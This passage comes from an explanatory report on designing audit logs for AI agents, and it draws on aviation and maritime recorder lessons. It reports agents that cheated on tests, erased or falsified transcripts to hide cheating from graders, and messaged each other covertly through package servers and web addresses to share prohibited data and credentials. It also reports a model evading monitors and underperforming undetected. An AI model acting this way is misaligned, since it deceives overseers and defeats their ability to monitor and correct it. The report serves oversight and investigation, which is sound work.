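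Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the arrangement cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes. Relying on the service is a small problem for the overnight firm, because it runs its own database, but a larger one for an agent that works at night on other companies' websites.

### Tracing an agent through the operating system

System-level tracing records what ran on a machine without relying on the harness. A program normally has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. On Linux, a tracer can use the eBPF feature to attach small monitoring programs to these requests. For each request, the tracer can log the time, the details and the process (the running program) that made it. It can also log which process started which. The harness records the process number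 of each command it launches, so an investigator can use the trace to find everything the command set off.

Suppose the sub-agent writes a script to correct the postcodes and runs it. The transcript may have only a single line about this, but the trace could show that the script read a file of customer records, contacted an address-lookup service 600 times and wrote a new file. If the script had also sent the customer file to an unknown network address, the trace would include the connection but probably not the contents.

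Tracing the agent's machine would add much less to the record of the 02:10 merge. It would show an encrypted connection to the database but not the merge itself, which would take place on another computer. A trace can also miss work that a command hands to a program that was already running, such as the scheduler that will send the 09:00 email, so it needs to cover those programs too.

Low-level events are also hard to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap. In their example, a log shows that someone clicked on a certain region of a web page, but the reader needs to know that the click was on the "approve" button. The harness's log can supply some of this meaning. But they also cite researchers who argue that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the surrounding system. On that view, the operating system's record of what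 ran deserves more trust than the harness's.

Tracing slows the machine, and the slowdown depends on the workload and on which events the tracer logs. A job that opens thousands of small files generates far more entries than one that waits for a database. Firms should measure the slowdown on their own agents. They could start by logging program launches, network connections and file changes, then add file reads where the data is sensitive. Pustozerova and colleagues still list efficient collection and storage of agent records as an open research problem.

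### What existing proposals ask for

There is no settled standard for an agent's audit log. Sharif's format and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, which has not endorsed either. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) offers another draft format. A request for an IETF meeting on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists a data model for records among the things that still need work.

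Many engineers will instead start with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for the data, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, running an agent or workflow, and using a tool. According to OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, the core fields include the operation, the provider, the model requested, the model that answered and the amount of text processed.

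OpenTelemetry still does not record the text of prompts and responses by default. Developers have to turn this on because the text often contains personal information, according to the vendor OpenObserve. Another vendor, TrueFoundry, says support for capturing the text varies between programming languages. A team could install OpenTelemetry, see a detailed chart of every session, and discover only after an incident that the prompts and responses were never recorded.

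The conventions may also change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is still marked "Development", and Greptime (2026), a vendor that tracks the changes, found no public date for a stable version. A log that uses the conventions should include the version it follows. Otherwise, investigators may later search for a field under the wrong name.

| Proposal | Text of inputs and outputs | Permissions | What ran |
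|---|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | Complete, kept by default | How the agent gained access to each tool | Tool actions, errors and state |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Full input and reasoning | Account used for each call; who delegated the task | Tool use and effects on the operating system |
| OpenTelemetry | Off unless developers switch it on | Not among the core fields that OpenObserve lists | Timed entries for tool use |
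| Sharif | Hashes only; any text goes in a separate system | Trust level; optionally, how the agent logged in | Calls and responses, with hashes of their contents |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Prompts and responses, with the option to keep the text elsewhere | A record of every change | The receiving service's own record |

The differences mostly reflect who will use the log. Ezell and colleagues write for people who must explain an accident, so they want nearly everything recorded. Pustozerova and colleagues are concerned with attacks, so they add records of memory, delegation and communication between agents that could reveal where an attacker got in. OpenTelemetry grew out of software monitoring, where people can answer many of the usual questions from timings and error rates. Sharif wants a log that a firm can show to an auditor without exposing personal data. For the Novak complaint,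 the lists from Ezell and Pustozerova are the most useful starting points, but Kühlewind and Birkholz have the best method for checking whether the agent had permission.

### Full content or metadata only

The hardest choice is whether to keep the text itself or only metadata, such as times, names, sizes and hashes. Metadata alone can leave out important details, as in the payment example in Sharif's draft. The log shows that the agent approved a £500 transfer with a stated confidence of 0.97, but not who the recipient was, because it holds only a hash of the payment details. The confidence figure is also hard to use because the draft gives no method for calculating it.

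If someone still has the original text, a hash can show that nobody has altered it. Otherwise, the hash is of little use. An investigator who suspected that the overnight agent had merged accounts by surname and postcode could hash a command that would do this and compare the result with the log, but the guess would have to match the original command exactly, including every space.

Keeping the text is risky because it may contain customers' details, trade secrets and passwords. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists logs among the places where agents can leak access tokens, and warns that text supplied by an attacker can distort the log. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how someone could attack a company only to force it to publish an incident report that reveals confidential information.

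These are good reasons to restrict who can read the text, but weaker reasons not to keep it. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store complete records by default and redact what goes into incident reports. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise separate the evidence a firm keeps from what it discloses. Passwords and tokens are the main exception. The recorder should replace each one with the name of the credential, so that an investigator can see which credential the agent used but no one reading the log can use it.

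A sensible design therefore has two stores: a main log for the metadata and a hash of each text, and a more restricted store for the text itself. Sharif allows this, and it would often be necessary in practice, because the format rejects any record larger than 256 kilobytes and the input to a single model call can exceed that. Sharif makes the second store optional, for firms that need raw data for debugging, but it should be compulsory for unattended sessions, since nobody was there to remember what the agent read or wrote. Both stores also need the same retention period. If the firm keeps its log for a year but deletes the text after 30 days, it will have only hashes of the deleted text for the remaining eleven months.

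## Recording reasoning, memory and messages between agents

A firm that keeps the full text of its sessions will still be missing some of the model's reasoning, because the provider decides how much of it to send back. Memory does pass through the harness, but it may change after the agent reads it and before an investigator does. Agents can also pass messages through services not designed for messaging.

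### What providers return as reasoning

A provider returns a model's reasoning to the customer as raw text, a summary or an encrypted block. Raw text is the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it. A summary is a shorter version that the provider generates from it. Only the provider can read an encrypted block, but the customer can store it and send it back so that the model can continue its work.

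OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give customers the raw reasoning text from their hosted models. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, the API (the interface through which a harness calls the model) returns reasoning items without their text. If OpenAI is not storing the responses, each item includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning by default. *Reasoning models*, an earlier version of the guide, adds that the API returns summaries only on request and that an organisation may have to complete verification first.

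According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns a model's raw reasoning. Every ordinary reasoning block includes an encrypted copy of the full text and may include a summary written by a different model. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no summary unless the harness requests one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with summaries off by default and sometimes empty even when a developer turns them on.

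| Source of the model | Raw reasoning | Summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted | Not returned | On request | By default when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Anthropic, hosted | Not returned | On request for newer models; by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | In every reasoning block |
| Google, hosted | Not returned | On request; sometimes empty | In every reasoning step |
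| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Available | Not needed | Not needed |

A firm that must have the raw reasoning text can run an open-weight model. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks people who host its open-weight models to return raw reasoning unless a request excludes it. But the firm may have to accept a weaker model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks.

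A harness that runs a hosted model with default settings can go for months without saving any readable reasoning. Nothing fails, because the reasoning fields are present but empty. Summaries can also stop without warning. JD42 reported this for one summary setting on OpenAI's developer forum, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer reported that a Gemini model had stopped returning summaries for ordinary requests but still returned them for streamed ones. These are individual complaints, but it takes little work to have the recorder track the share of calls that return a summary and raise an alarm when it drops.

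Encrypted blocks are also easy to lose. Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety and returns it in a separate type of encrypted block. A program that saves only the ordinary type will drop these blocks without raising an error.

The log should also include the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI and Google report for each response. In a sample response from OpenAI's earlier guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (86 percent) were reasoning. A three-line summary looks much the same whether the model wrote 200 reasoning tokens or 20,000, so an investigator can use the count to see how much the summary leaves out.

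### Who can read the reasoning after an incident

Suppose the sales firm's overnight agent used a hosted model with summaries switched on. For the call that led to the 02:10 merge, the log might contain the line "Checking the matching rule before merging". The firm could read only this summary of the reasoning. The provider could read the full reasoning if it still had a copy, or if the firm supplied the encrypted block and the provider could still decrypt it. Novak, whose account the agent merged with his brother's, could see only what the firm chose to show him.

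The firm cannot rely on sending the block back and asking the model to repeat its reasoning to solve this problem. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse. Some blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it, so a firm should be cautious about closing the account during an investigation.

The firm should store the encrypted blocks anyway, because they may be the only copies left if its contract bars the provider from retaining data. But their value as evidence depends on the provider's cooperation, so the contract should state whether the provider would decrypt them after an incident, for whom, and for how long it would be able to do so.

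The METR and Redwood investigators could read raw reasoning in the July case because OpenAI had built the models and run the agents, and chose to give them access. If an ordinary customer had run the agents, its own files would have contained summaries at most.

### What raw reasoning can show

Raw reasoning can show whether an agent overlooked a rule or knowingly broke it. If the overnight agent had written "these could be relatives, but the job is due by morning", the firm would know that the agent had seen the risk. Adding information to the prompt would then be unlikely to prevent a repeat, and the firm would do better to require approval for merges. Ezell and colleagues give a real example, first described by Baker and colleagues in 2025, in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought during an evaluation showed its plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Ezell and colleagues also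 expect reasoning to help explain how an agent came to follow an instruction hidden in a web page or email.

Recorded reasoning also helps to find patterns across many sessions. After the July incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. This rise would have been hard to see from a log of actions alone, because a note left in shared storage can look like a test of the storage.

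### How far to trust the reasoning

Researchers measure several properties of a model's written reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to act. It is monitorable if a reader could use it to catch misbehaviour. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because an incomplete account may still reveal the misbehaviour. Reasoning is controllable if the model can change its reasoning text when told to. Faithfulness matters most to an investigator, but it is hard to measure because there is no independent record of the model's reasons to compare with the text. Much of the 2026 evidence is about monitorability and controllability.

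Training can make a model's logged reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide the behaviour. The log of a session with such a model would contain innocent-looking reasoning next to the same cheating. A customer usually cannot tell whether a provider has trained a model this way.

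In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning was reassuring. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words or to write only in lower case. The models mostly failed to follow these instructions, so they would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of their reasoning.

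GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, weakened that argument. Forkast, a news site, reports that chain-of-thought controllability rose from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra. Forkast calls this an improvement, but it is a disadvantage for investigators. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and states that Astra's monitorability has decreased. Astra is also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

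*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, which says OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability under two conditions. In one, OpenAI did not try to change how Astra behaved towards monitors, and in the other it gave Astra an incentive to evade them. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths. Under pressure to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

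According to OpenAI, the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told it to. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning concealed in unrelated text, so it thinks evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The sales firm's task of merging duplicate customers is one of these. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but if the monitors that raised the flags relied on the models' reasoning, some of the difference could be due to less revealing reasoning.

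Future models may put less of their reasoning into text. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass internal data through the same layers several times before writing the next piece of text. More of the reasoning can then happen in internal data that no transcript contains. The safety experts Fortune cites were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the method until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight.

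An investigator should therefore give much more weight to what an agent's reasoning contains than to what it lacks. A written plan to break a rule is strong evidence, especially if the agent's actions match it, but the absence of one doesn't show that the agent had no such plan. Absence from a provider's summary is even weaker evidence, because the model that wrote the summary may have left out the relevant line.

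Some products offer a substitute that needs careful labelling. Several of Anthropic's newer models can write a progress update before a tool call, briefly noting what they have found and what they will do next. They write these updates for the person watching the agent, so the log should treat them as statements to a reader. When summaries of reasoning are switched on, however, the recorder cannot tell them from progress updates. The models also write fewer updates during long chains of tool calls, which are typical of overnight sessions.

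### Memory: which version the agent read

An agent's memory may be a text file, a database or a set of notes that the harness searches. If the log keeps only the current contents, an investigator will see the memory as the last session left it. Even a full version history can mislead. Suppose the overnight agent had a file of rules about customers:

| Time | Event | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February, 15:20 | An earlier session writes "same surname and postcode means duplicate" | 6 |
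| 10 February, 18:01 | The overnight agent reads the file | 6 |
| 10 February, 19:30 | A colleague adds "except relatives" | 7 |
| 11 February, 02:10 | The agent merges the accounts | 6 is still in its input |
| 11 February, 03:00 | The sub-agent reads the file | 7 |

The entry for 18:01 shows that the agent never saw the exception. With only the version history, a reviewer could conclude that the agent broke a rule that had been in force for more than six hours. The firm wrongly assumed that a running session would pick up a change to the file.

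Each time an agent reads its notes, the log should record the version, the time and the model call that received it. If the harness retrieves only the notes that match a search, the log should also record the search and the notes it returned. Each time an agent changes its notes, the log should record the text before and after, the session and the model call that caused the change. An investigator can use the record of that model call to find out where a bad rule came from. The earlier session may have copied the rule from a customer's email, in which case an attacker could have planted it more than a week before it did any damage.

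Providers also carry reasoning from one turn to the next, which serves as memory that the firm cannot read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models do this by default, while earlier models did not reuse reasoning from previous turns. The reasoning may be lost if the harness switches models. With Anthropic, a switch from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops it, but a switch in the other direction on Anthropic's own API keeps it. A harness may switch models automatically, for example after a safety filter refuses a request, and the API returns no error when it drops the reasoning.

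An agent that suddenly abandons a sensible plan may have lost the reasoning behind it. Detecting this requires recording which model answered each call. OpenAI's responses also include a field showing whether reasoning from earlier turns was available, but that field is not enough by itself, because the API leaves out reasoning from another model family even when the setting allows earlier reasoning.

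### Shortened context

Long sessions lose information through compaction, which the provider may carry out instead of the harness. OpenAI lists compaction among the features GPT-6 Astra supports. Suppose the overnight agent noticed at 21:00 that some customers at one address were relatives, and the harness compacted the session at 01:30. If the replacement text omitted this point, the agent would have started the merge without that information. The complete transcript would still contain the 21:00 note, so an investigator might conclude that the agent had ignored it.

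The log should record each compaction as an event, with its time and trigger, the full text beforehand, the replacement text, and the model and instructions that produced it. Without this record, someone would have to compare the exact inputs to hundreds of successive model calls to work out what changed. If the provider does the compaction on its own servers, the firm should check whether it can read the result. The log should record deletions without a replacement in the same way, such as when a harness clears old tool results to save space.

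Compaction also gives an agent a way to interfere with the record. OpenAI found that models had sometimes abused it while trying to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs given to its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the false tool calls that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts, unless OpenAI means only that no attempt changed the stored text. Either way, the recorder should copy the text before compaction starts and keep the copy where compaction cannot reach it.

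The recorder should not edit the live conversation. On Anthropic's newest models, the API checks whether the instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed since the model produced its reasoning, and may reject the request if they have. If the recorder needs to remove a password, it should do so only in the log's copy of the conversation.

### Messages through channels the designer provided

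OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through a collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few sub-agents, divide up the work and exchange information with them. Other designs use a protocol for communication between different companies' agents, a shared file, or a queue from which agents take tasks. A designer knows about these channels in advance and can record every message that passes through them.

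| Channel | What identifies the sender | What identifies the receiver | What a log may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration tool | The session that called the tool | The session whose input included the message | Whether a delivered message ever reached the model |
| Shared file | The session that wrote each version | Every session that opened the file | Reads, if the log covers only changes |
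| Task queue | The session that added the task | The session that took it | Tasks that an agent took and then dropped |
| Protocol between companies | The sending company's record | The receiving company's record | Either half, if one company keeps no log |

Suppose that at 03:40 a sub-agent warns its parent agent, "One account now has two first names." The parent finishes at 05:00 without acting on the warning. If the log shows only that the sub-agent sent the message, nobody can tell whether the parent ignored it or never received it. The log needs to record when the message was sent, when it was delivered, and the first model call whose input contained it. The last entry proves that the message was in the model's input, but not that it influenced the model.

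The harness or the service should supply the sender's identity, because an agent can sign a message with any name. When agents write to a shared file, the log should link each line to the session that wrote it.

Bengio and colleagues include auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but they say multi-agent practice is still being researched. So a firm that runs several agents together does not yet have a settled method for logging them.

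### Messages through improvised channels

Recording the collaboration tool would not have caught the message board in the July incident, because the agents did not use the tool. OpenAI found that, in rare cases, agents had learned during training to communicate by other means even when the tool was switched off. This seems to have started when agents wrote notes into shared systems as a form of memory or to test how the systems worked, and other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone.

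The earliest file on its package server that OpenAI can trace to an agent dates from April 20. On May 12 an agent left a note asking any other agent to upload a missing file it needed, and other agents began to find such notes the next day. By June 17 agents were holding two-way exchanges on a second server. In a transcript, each step would look like an ordinary request to a software repository. One transcript shows an agent creating a file, and another shows a different agent opening it, but neither shows that a message passed between them.

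The shared service handles both requests, so its log can connect them. Designers should list everything two sessions can both reach, such as package servers, web caches, databases and file stores, and record who writes to and reads from each. Searching the agents' reasoning can also help, and OpenAI found many of its cases that way, but it works only if the agents mention what they are doing. If models become harder to monitor, the services' records will matter more.

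These records must include the names and addresses that agents request as well as the contents of files. OpenAI illustrates what it saw with a made-up web address in which an agent offers the answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. Such a message works even if no file exists at that address, because other agents can read the address in a shared index. The service should therefore log failed requests too.

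Shared accounts are a problem here too, because OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credentials for the package server. Giving each session its own credentials would solve this, as long as agents could not share them.

Logging which agents read each message shows how far it spread. Responders could use a log of posts to identify the agent that shared the Hugging Face credentials on the message board. If reads were logged too, they could identify every agent that might have used the credentials, including those that never posted, and stop those sessions first. They could also see which agents read about the attack and did not join it.

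Agents can still communicate through services that the firm does not control. In July some agents put a small program into a long web address and had an outside screenshot website run it. The program collected data, which the agents read from the returned image. The firm's network gateway can record the full address and the image if it can decrypt the traffic, but a text search of the log would miss anything that appears only in the image.

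## What cockpit and ship recorders teach about full-crew audio and gaps

Aviation and shipping have long had to record what crews say and do when they are not talking to anyone outside. An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders: a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and altitude, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound. Many large ships carry a voyage data recorder, which stores both kinds of data. The first cockpit voice recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of sound, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). Regulators have since changed what the devices record, for how long and on what power, often after an accident in which investigators needed something that had not been recorded.

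### Why the talk switch does not control the recorder

A pilot presses a switch to speak on the radio or on the interphone, the crew's wired line. If the recorder received only what passed through that switch, it would capture little beyond what pilots chose to transmit. If the first officer muttered a doubt to the captain, a more distant microphone might pick it up, mixed with engine noise, or the recorder might miss it entirely.

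US design rules avoid this with four separate channels. The first two carry each pilot's microphone and headset sound. The third carries an area microphone, which the FAA says is usually on the overhead panel between the pilots. The fourth carries sound from any further crew stations or, if there are none, the passenger-announcement microphone, according to a copy of the small-airplane rule on LegalFix. For airliners, section 25.1457 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also requires the installation to record the crew microphones without interruption, as far as is practicable, whatever the position of the talk switch. Aviation calls this a hot microphone. A more general name is full-crew audio, because it records every crew member's microphone all the time.

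The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had asked for such a rule. The FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008) reproduces the NTSB's recommendation to record uninterrupted sound from each crew member and from the area microphone. The recommendation made an exception for handheld microphones, which the recorder has to capture only while someone holds the switch down.

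Pilots normally hear their own voices in their headsets while they transmit, an effect called sidetone. With the microphones kept live to feed the recorder continuously, they could have heard themselves for the whole flight, so section 25.1457 allows sidetone only while the radio, interphone or announcement system is in use.

The area microphone also picks up evidence that nobody intended to report. The FAA's examples include engine noise, stall warnings, landing gear movement, and "other clicks and pops". Investigators can use such sounds to work out engine speed or when a system failed.

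Apollo astronauts could choose between a push-to-talk mode and a voice-operated mode, in which speaking opened the channel. A voice-operated recorder saves tape, but it can cut off the first syllable and misses anything too quiet to trigger it.

In an agent session, sending a message to the user is like pressing the talk switch. The chat history holds only what the agent sent, so the recorder has to take its copy earlier. Each agent needs its own channel, or an investigator will have to guess which one produced a line. A log that starts only when something looks wrong has the same weakness as the voice-operated mode, because it misses the steps that led to the error. The counterpart of the sidetone rule is that the recorder's output should stay out of the agent's input. In July, agents that merely expected a scorer to read their transcripts began to falsify them.

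The comparison is weakest for the area microphone. Sound fills a cockpit, so one microphone can pick up an event that no designer foresaw. No single medium carries all of an agent's activity in this way. Operating-system traces and network gateways come closest, but neither covers everything. A firm may also never see its hosted model's raw reasoning if the provider withholds it, whereas an airline doesn't need the microphone maker's permission to hear its own pilots.

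### Alaska Airlines flight 1282: a working recorder with the wrong two hours

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The pilots returned and landed safely. The voice recorder was undamaged but held nothing from the flight. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the recovered audio began at 18:31:29, about an hour and 20 minutes after the panel separated and more than an hour after landing.

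The recorder worked as designed, keeping at least the last two hours of audio and running for as long as the aircraft had power. The airline's manual told crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker, if possible, once the aircraft was secure after an accident, but this crew did not. By the time maintenance staff came to pull it, the recorder had overwritten the audio of the emergency with audio from the parked aircraft.

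The captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to reach each other on the interphone and failed. Investigators knew that the cabin was very loud, but because of the loss they could not determine whether anything else had contributed to the crew's trouble communicating in oxygen masks. The answer matters because the remedy might lie in the equipment, the procedures or the training. The flight data recorder had kept about 68 hours of data, but it did not show who could hear whom.

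The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that lost useful audio because the recorder overwrote it. Ten concern runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway where it should not be. These events usually cause no damage, so the aircraft keeps operating, perhaps for several more flights, and the recorder keeps replacing old audio with new. The NTSB also notes late notification in three of the ten. The FAA describes an earlier case from San Francisco in 2017, when an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway, descended to 100 feet and passed over an aircraft waiting there. The recording was overwritten before the airline's officials knew how serious the event had been.

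Asking crews to save the recording has worked poorly. The NTSB called for a checklist step in 2002, and the FAA issued an advisory notice in 2003 and further non-binding guidance in 2016. In 2025 the NTSB concluded that operators still lacked effective measures, and asked the FAA to require procedures that also involve ground staff. Alaska Airlines has already made its dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers share responsibility for saving recordings.

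The other remedy is a longer recording. European rules have required 25 hours on large new aircraft since January 2021. The FAA's 25-hour rule took effect on 2 February 2026, and the agency's *InFO 26013* (2026) summarises the deadlines for operators.

| Aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | When the 25-hour requirement applies |
|---|---|
| New airliners, and other new transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | Built from 16 May 2025 |
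| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 seats | Built from 2 February 2027 |
| Other new, lighter aircraft | Built from 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners, and existing transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

The last row comes from a 2024 act of Congress. The FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule, partly because of the cost, but must bring its regulations into line with the act by May 2027. In a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. For an existing aircraft, the replacement device alone costs about $25,000, and the FAA put the total for 23,273 aircraft at $582 million. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft that would need one, and the manufacturer L3Harris counted 8,243. Either count would make the total much smaller, but adding the capacity later would still cost several times as much per aircraft.

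If the sales firm had kept a two-hour log, it would have lost the record of the 02:10 merge before anyone arrived at work. A 25-hour log would still have held that record when Novak complained at 09:15, but not if a customer had noticed the wrong invoice a week later. A longer buffer helps only if people discover the problem before the relevant records are overwritten. An agent log also needs a way to freeze those records as soon as anyone reports a problem, and the people or agents involved should not be the only ones who can trigger the freeze.

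A firm running AI agents has less excuse than an airline for overwriting a record, because a harness can copy each entry to another machine within seconds, while a cockpit recorder stores its audio in a small device that must survive a crash. However, a flight has an obvious end, when the crew is present and has a checklist to follow, whereas an overnight agent session may end with nobody there to save the record.

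### The removal record that nobody made

The NTSB traced the blowout itself to a missing record. Workers in Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts that held the panel down and opened it so that others could repair rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure required a removal record listing the work and inspections needed to put everything back, but nobody created one. Someone then closed the panel without the bolts, and no inspector checked it. The aircraft had made 154 flights by the time of the accident. None of the workers said they knew who had opened the panel.

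The removal record was supposed to trigger the inspection, so leaving it out also cancelled the check that might have caught the mistake. The same fault can occur with an agent log if reviewers look only at actions marked as risky in the log, because they will never see an action that wasn't logged. The overnight firm could guard against this by comparing its customer table from the evening with the table the next morning, and checking that every difference has a log entry.

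Boeing relied on workers to write the record, and few of them had experience with this task. A harness writes its entries automatically, so nobody has to remember to write them.

### Who can erase a cockpit recording

The people in an aircraft may be able to erase some of its voice recording, although the aircraft itself, unlike an agent, cannot edit its own recorder. US operating rules allow a voice recorder with an erasure feature, so long as it can erase only sound recorded more than 15 minutes earlier, according to the copy of section 91.609 in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*.

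Even so, a pilot who used the feature would leave a blank, and could not easily replace the conversation with a different one in the same voices. The false tool calls of July were closer to that kind of replacement. Accident boards mainly check whether a recording exists and whether they can make out the words. They rarely have to consider whether someone made it up to mislead them. Aviation's recorder rules offer very little protection against forged entries, so anyone who uses them for an agent log has to add it.

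### Jeju Air flight 2216: a recorder that stopped with the power

On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 met a flock of birds as it approached Muan in South Korea. It landed on its belly, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. The country's Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board (ARAIB) found feathers and bird blood in both engines. Both recorders had stopped at 08:58:50, four minutes and seven seconds before the aircraft hit the embankment, according to ARAIB's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025).

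The recorders stopped six seconds before the pilots declared an emergency. The recordings cover the approach until the aircraft was at 498 feet, but not what the crew said as they turned back and landed with the wheels up.

ARAIB's preliminary report does not explain why the recorders stopped. In January 2025 the leading theory was a complete loss of electrical power, because the aircraft's automatic position broadcasts ended at the same time, according to AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash*. Investigators have since estimated that the aircraft was moving at about 374 km/h as it met the runway and 232 km/h when it struck the embankment, according to Paik (2026), in *Jeju Air jet in deadly crash moving up to 374 kilometers*. Video also shows about 30 seconds between the landing and the collision. Investigators can use estimates like these to explain the force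 of the impact, but not to recover what the pilots said to each other about the engines, the landing gear or the choice of runway.

A backup battery for the voice recorder might have saved the audio. According to The Korea Times (2025), several Korean media outlets reported that the aircraft did not have one, and such a battery supplies more than nine minutes of power. That is over twice the length of the gap. The FAA noted in its 2008 rule that the NTSB had recommended a ten-minute independent supply, to be fitted to existing aircraft by 2005. The FAA instead required it on newly built airliners, from April 2010. Boeing had delivered this aircraft to its first operator, Ryanair, in September 2009, before that requirement took effect.

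South Korea's transport ministry told a parliamentary committee in March 2025 that it would require the backup battery on aircraft newly introduced by the country's airlines, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Implementation of Auxiliary Power Units for Black Boxes in Newly Introduced Aircraft*. The US design rule requires the battery to power the voice recorder and the area microphone, but not the flight data recorder or the pilots' own microphones, so in a total power failure it preserves only one audio channel, from the middle of the cockpit.

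An agent log should keep recording when the system it records fails. The container resets in July erased parts of transcripts but not the message board, which was on another server. The aircraft's position broadcasts stopped at the same second as the recorders, even though they had seemed to be a separate record of the flight. Similarly, two copies of an agent log count as one if they depend on the same machine, administrator account or network connection.

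An aircraft has to keep flying when its recorder fails, so aviation can only try to prevent the failure. An AI agent can usually stop, so a firm can forbid it to act whenever its actions cannot be recorded. This rule, called fail-closed logging, needs its own software safeguards.

### El Faro: one side of a telephone call

The cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October 2015, killing all 33 people on board. In August 2016, US investigators recovered its voyage data recorder from a depth of about 4,600 metres. The recorder held about 26 hours of data, including sound from microphones on the bridge.

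People outside the bridge were also trying to save the ship. When an officer telephoned the engine room, the bridge microphones picked up his words but not the engineer's reply. The engineers knew most about why the ship was losing propulsion, and none of them survived. There is no direct record of what they saw or tried, so investigators had to infer what they had reported from the bridge's half of the calls and from what the officers repeated aloud.

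El Faro's recorder was a simplified type that had to keep only 12 hours of data. In 2012 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping, adopted a new standard for recorders installed from July 2014. These must keep at least 48 hours in each of two protected capsules, one fixed to the ship and one that floats free if the ship sinks, and 30 days in a separate internal store. Ships with older recorders did not have to replace them. Longer storage guards against overwriting, but the same bridge microphones would still have recorded only one side of each call.

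A designer of agent logs should therefore check separately how many hours the log covers and which places it records. If the overnight agent sends the postcodes to another company's agent, the firm's log may hold every question in full for a year and still lack the work behind the answers. The log should at least name who runs the other agent and which of their records covers the exchange, so that an investigator knows whom to ask. Recording the exchange is easier with text than with telephone audio, because a harness can store an incoming reply word for word, but the other agent's reasoning and tool calls stay outside the firm's log.

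### Dali: sound without measurements

The container ship Dali lost electrical power as it left Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and struck a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six members of a road crew. During the blackout, the ship's recorder stopped receiving sensor data for about a minute, but it kept recording sound from the wheelhouse because it had a reserve power supply.

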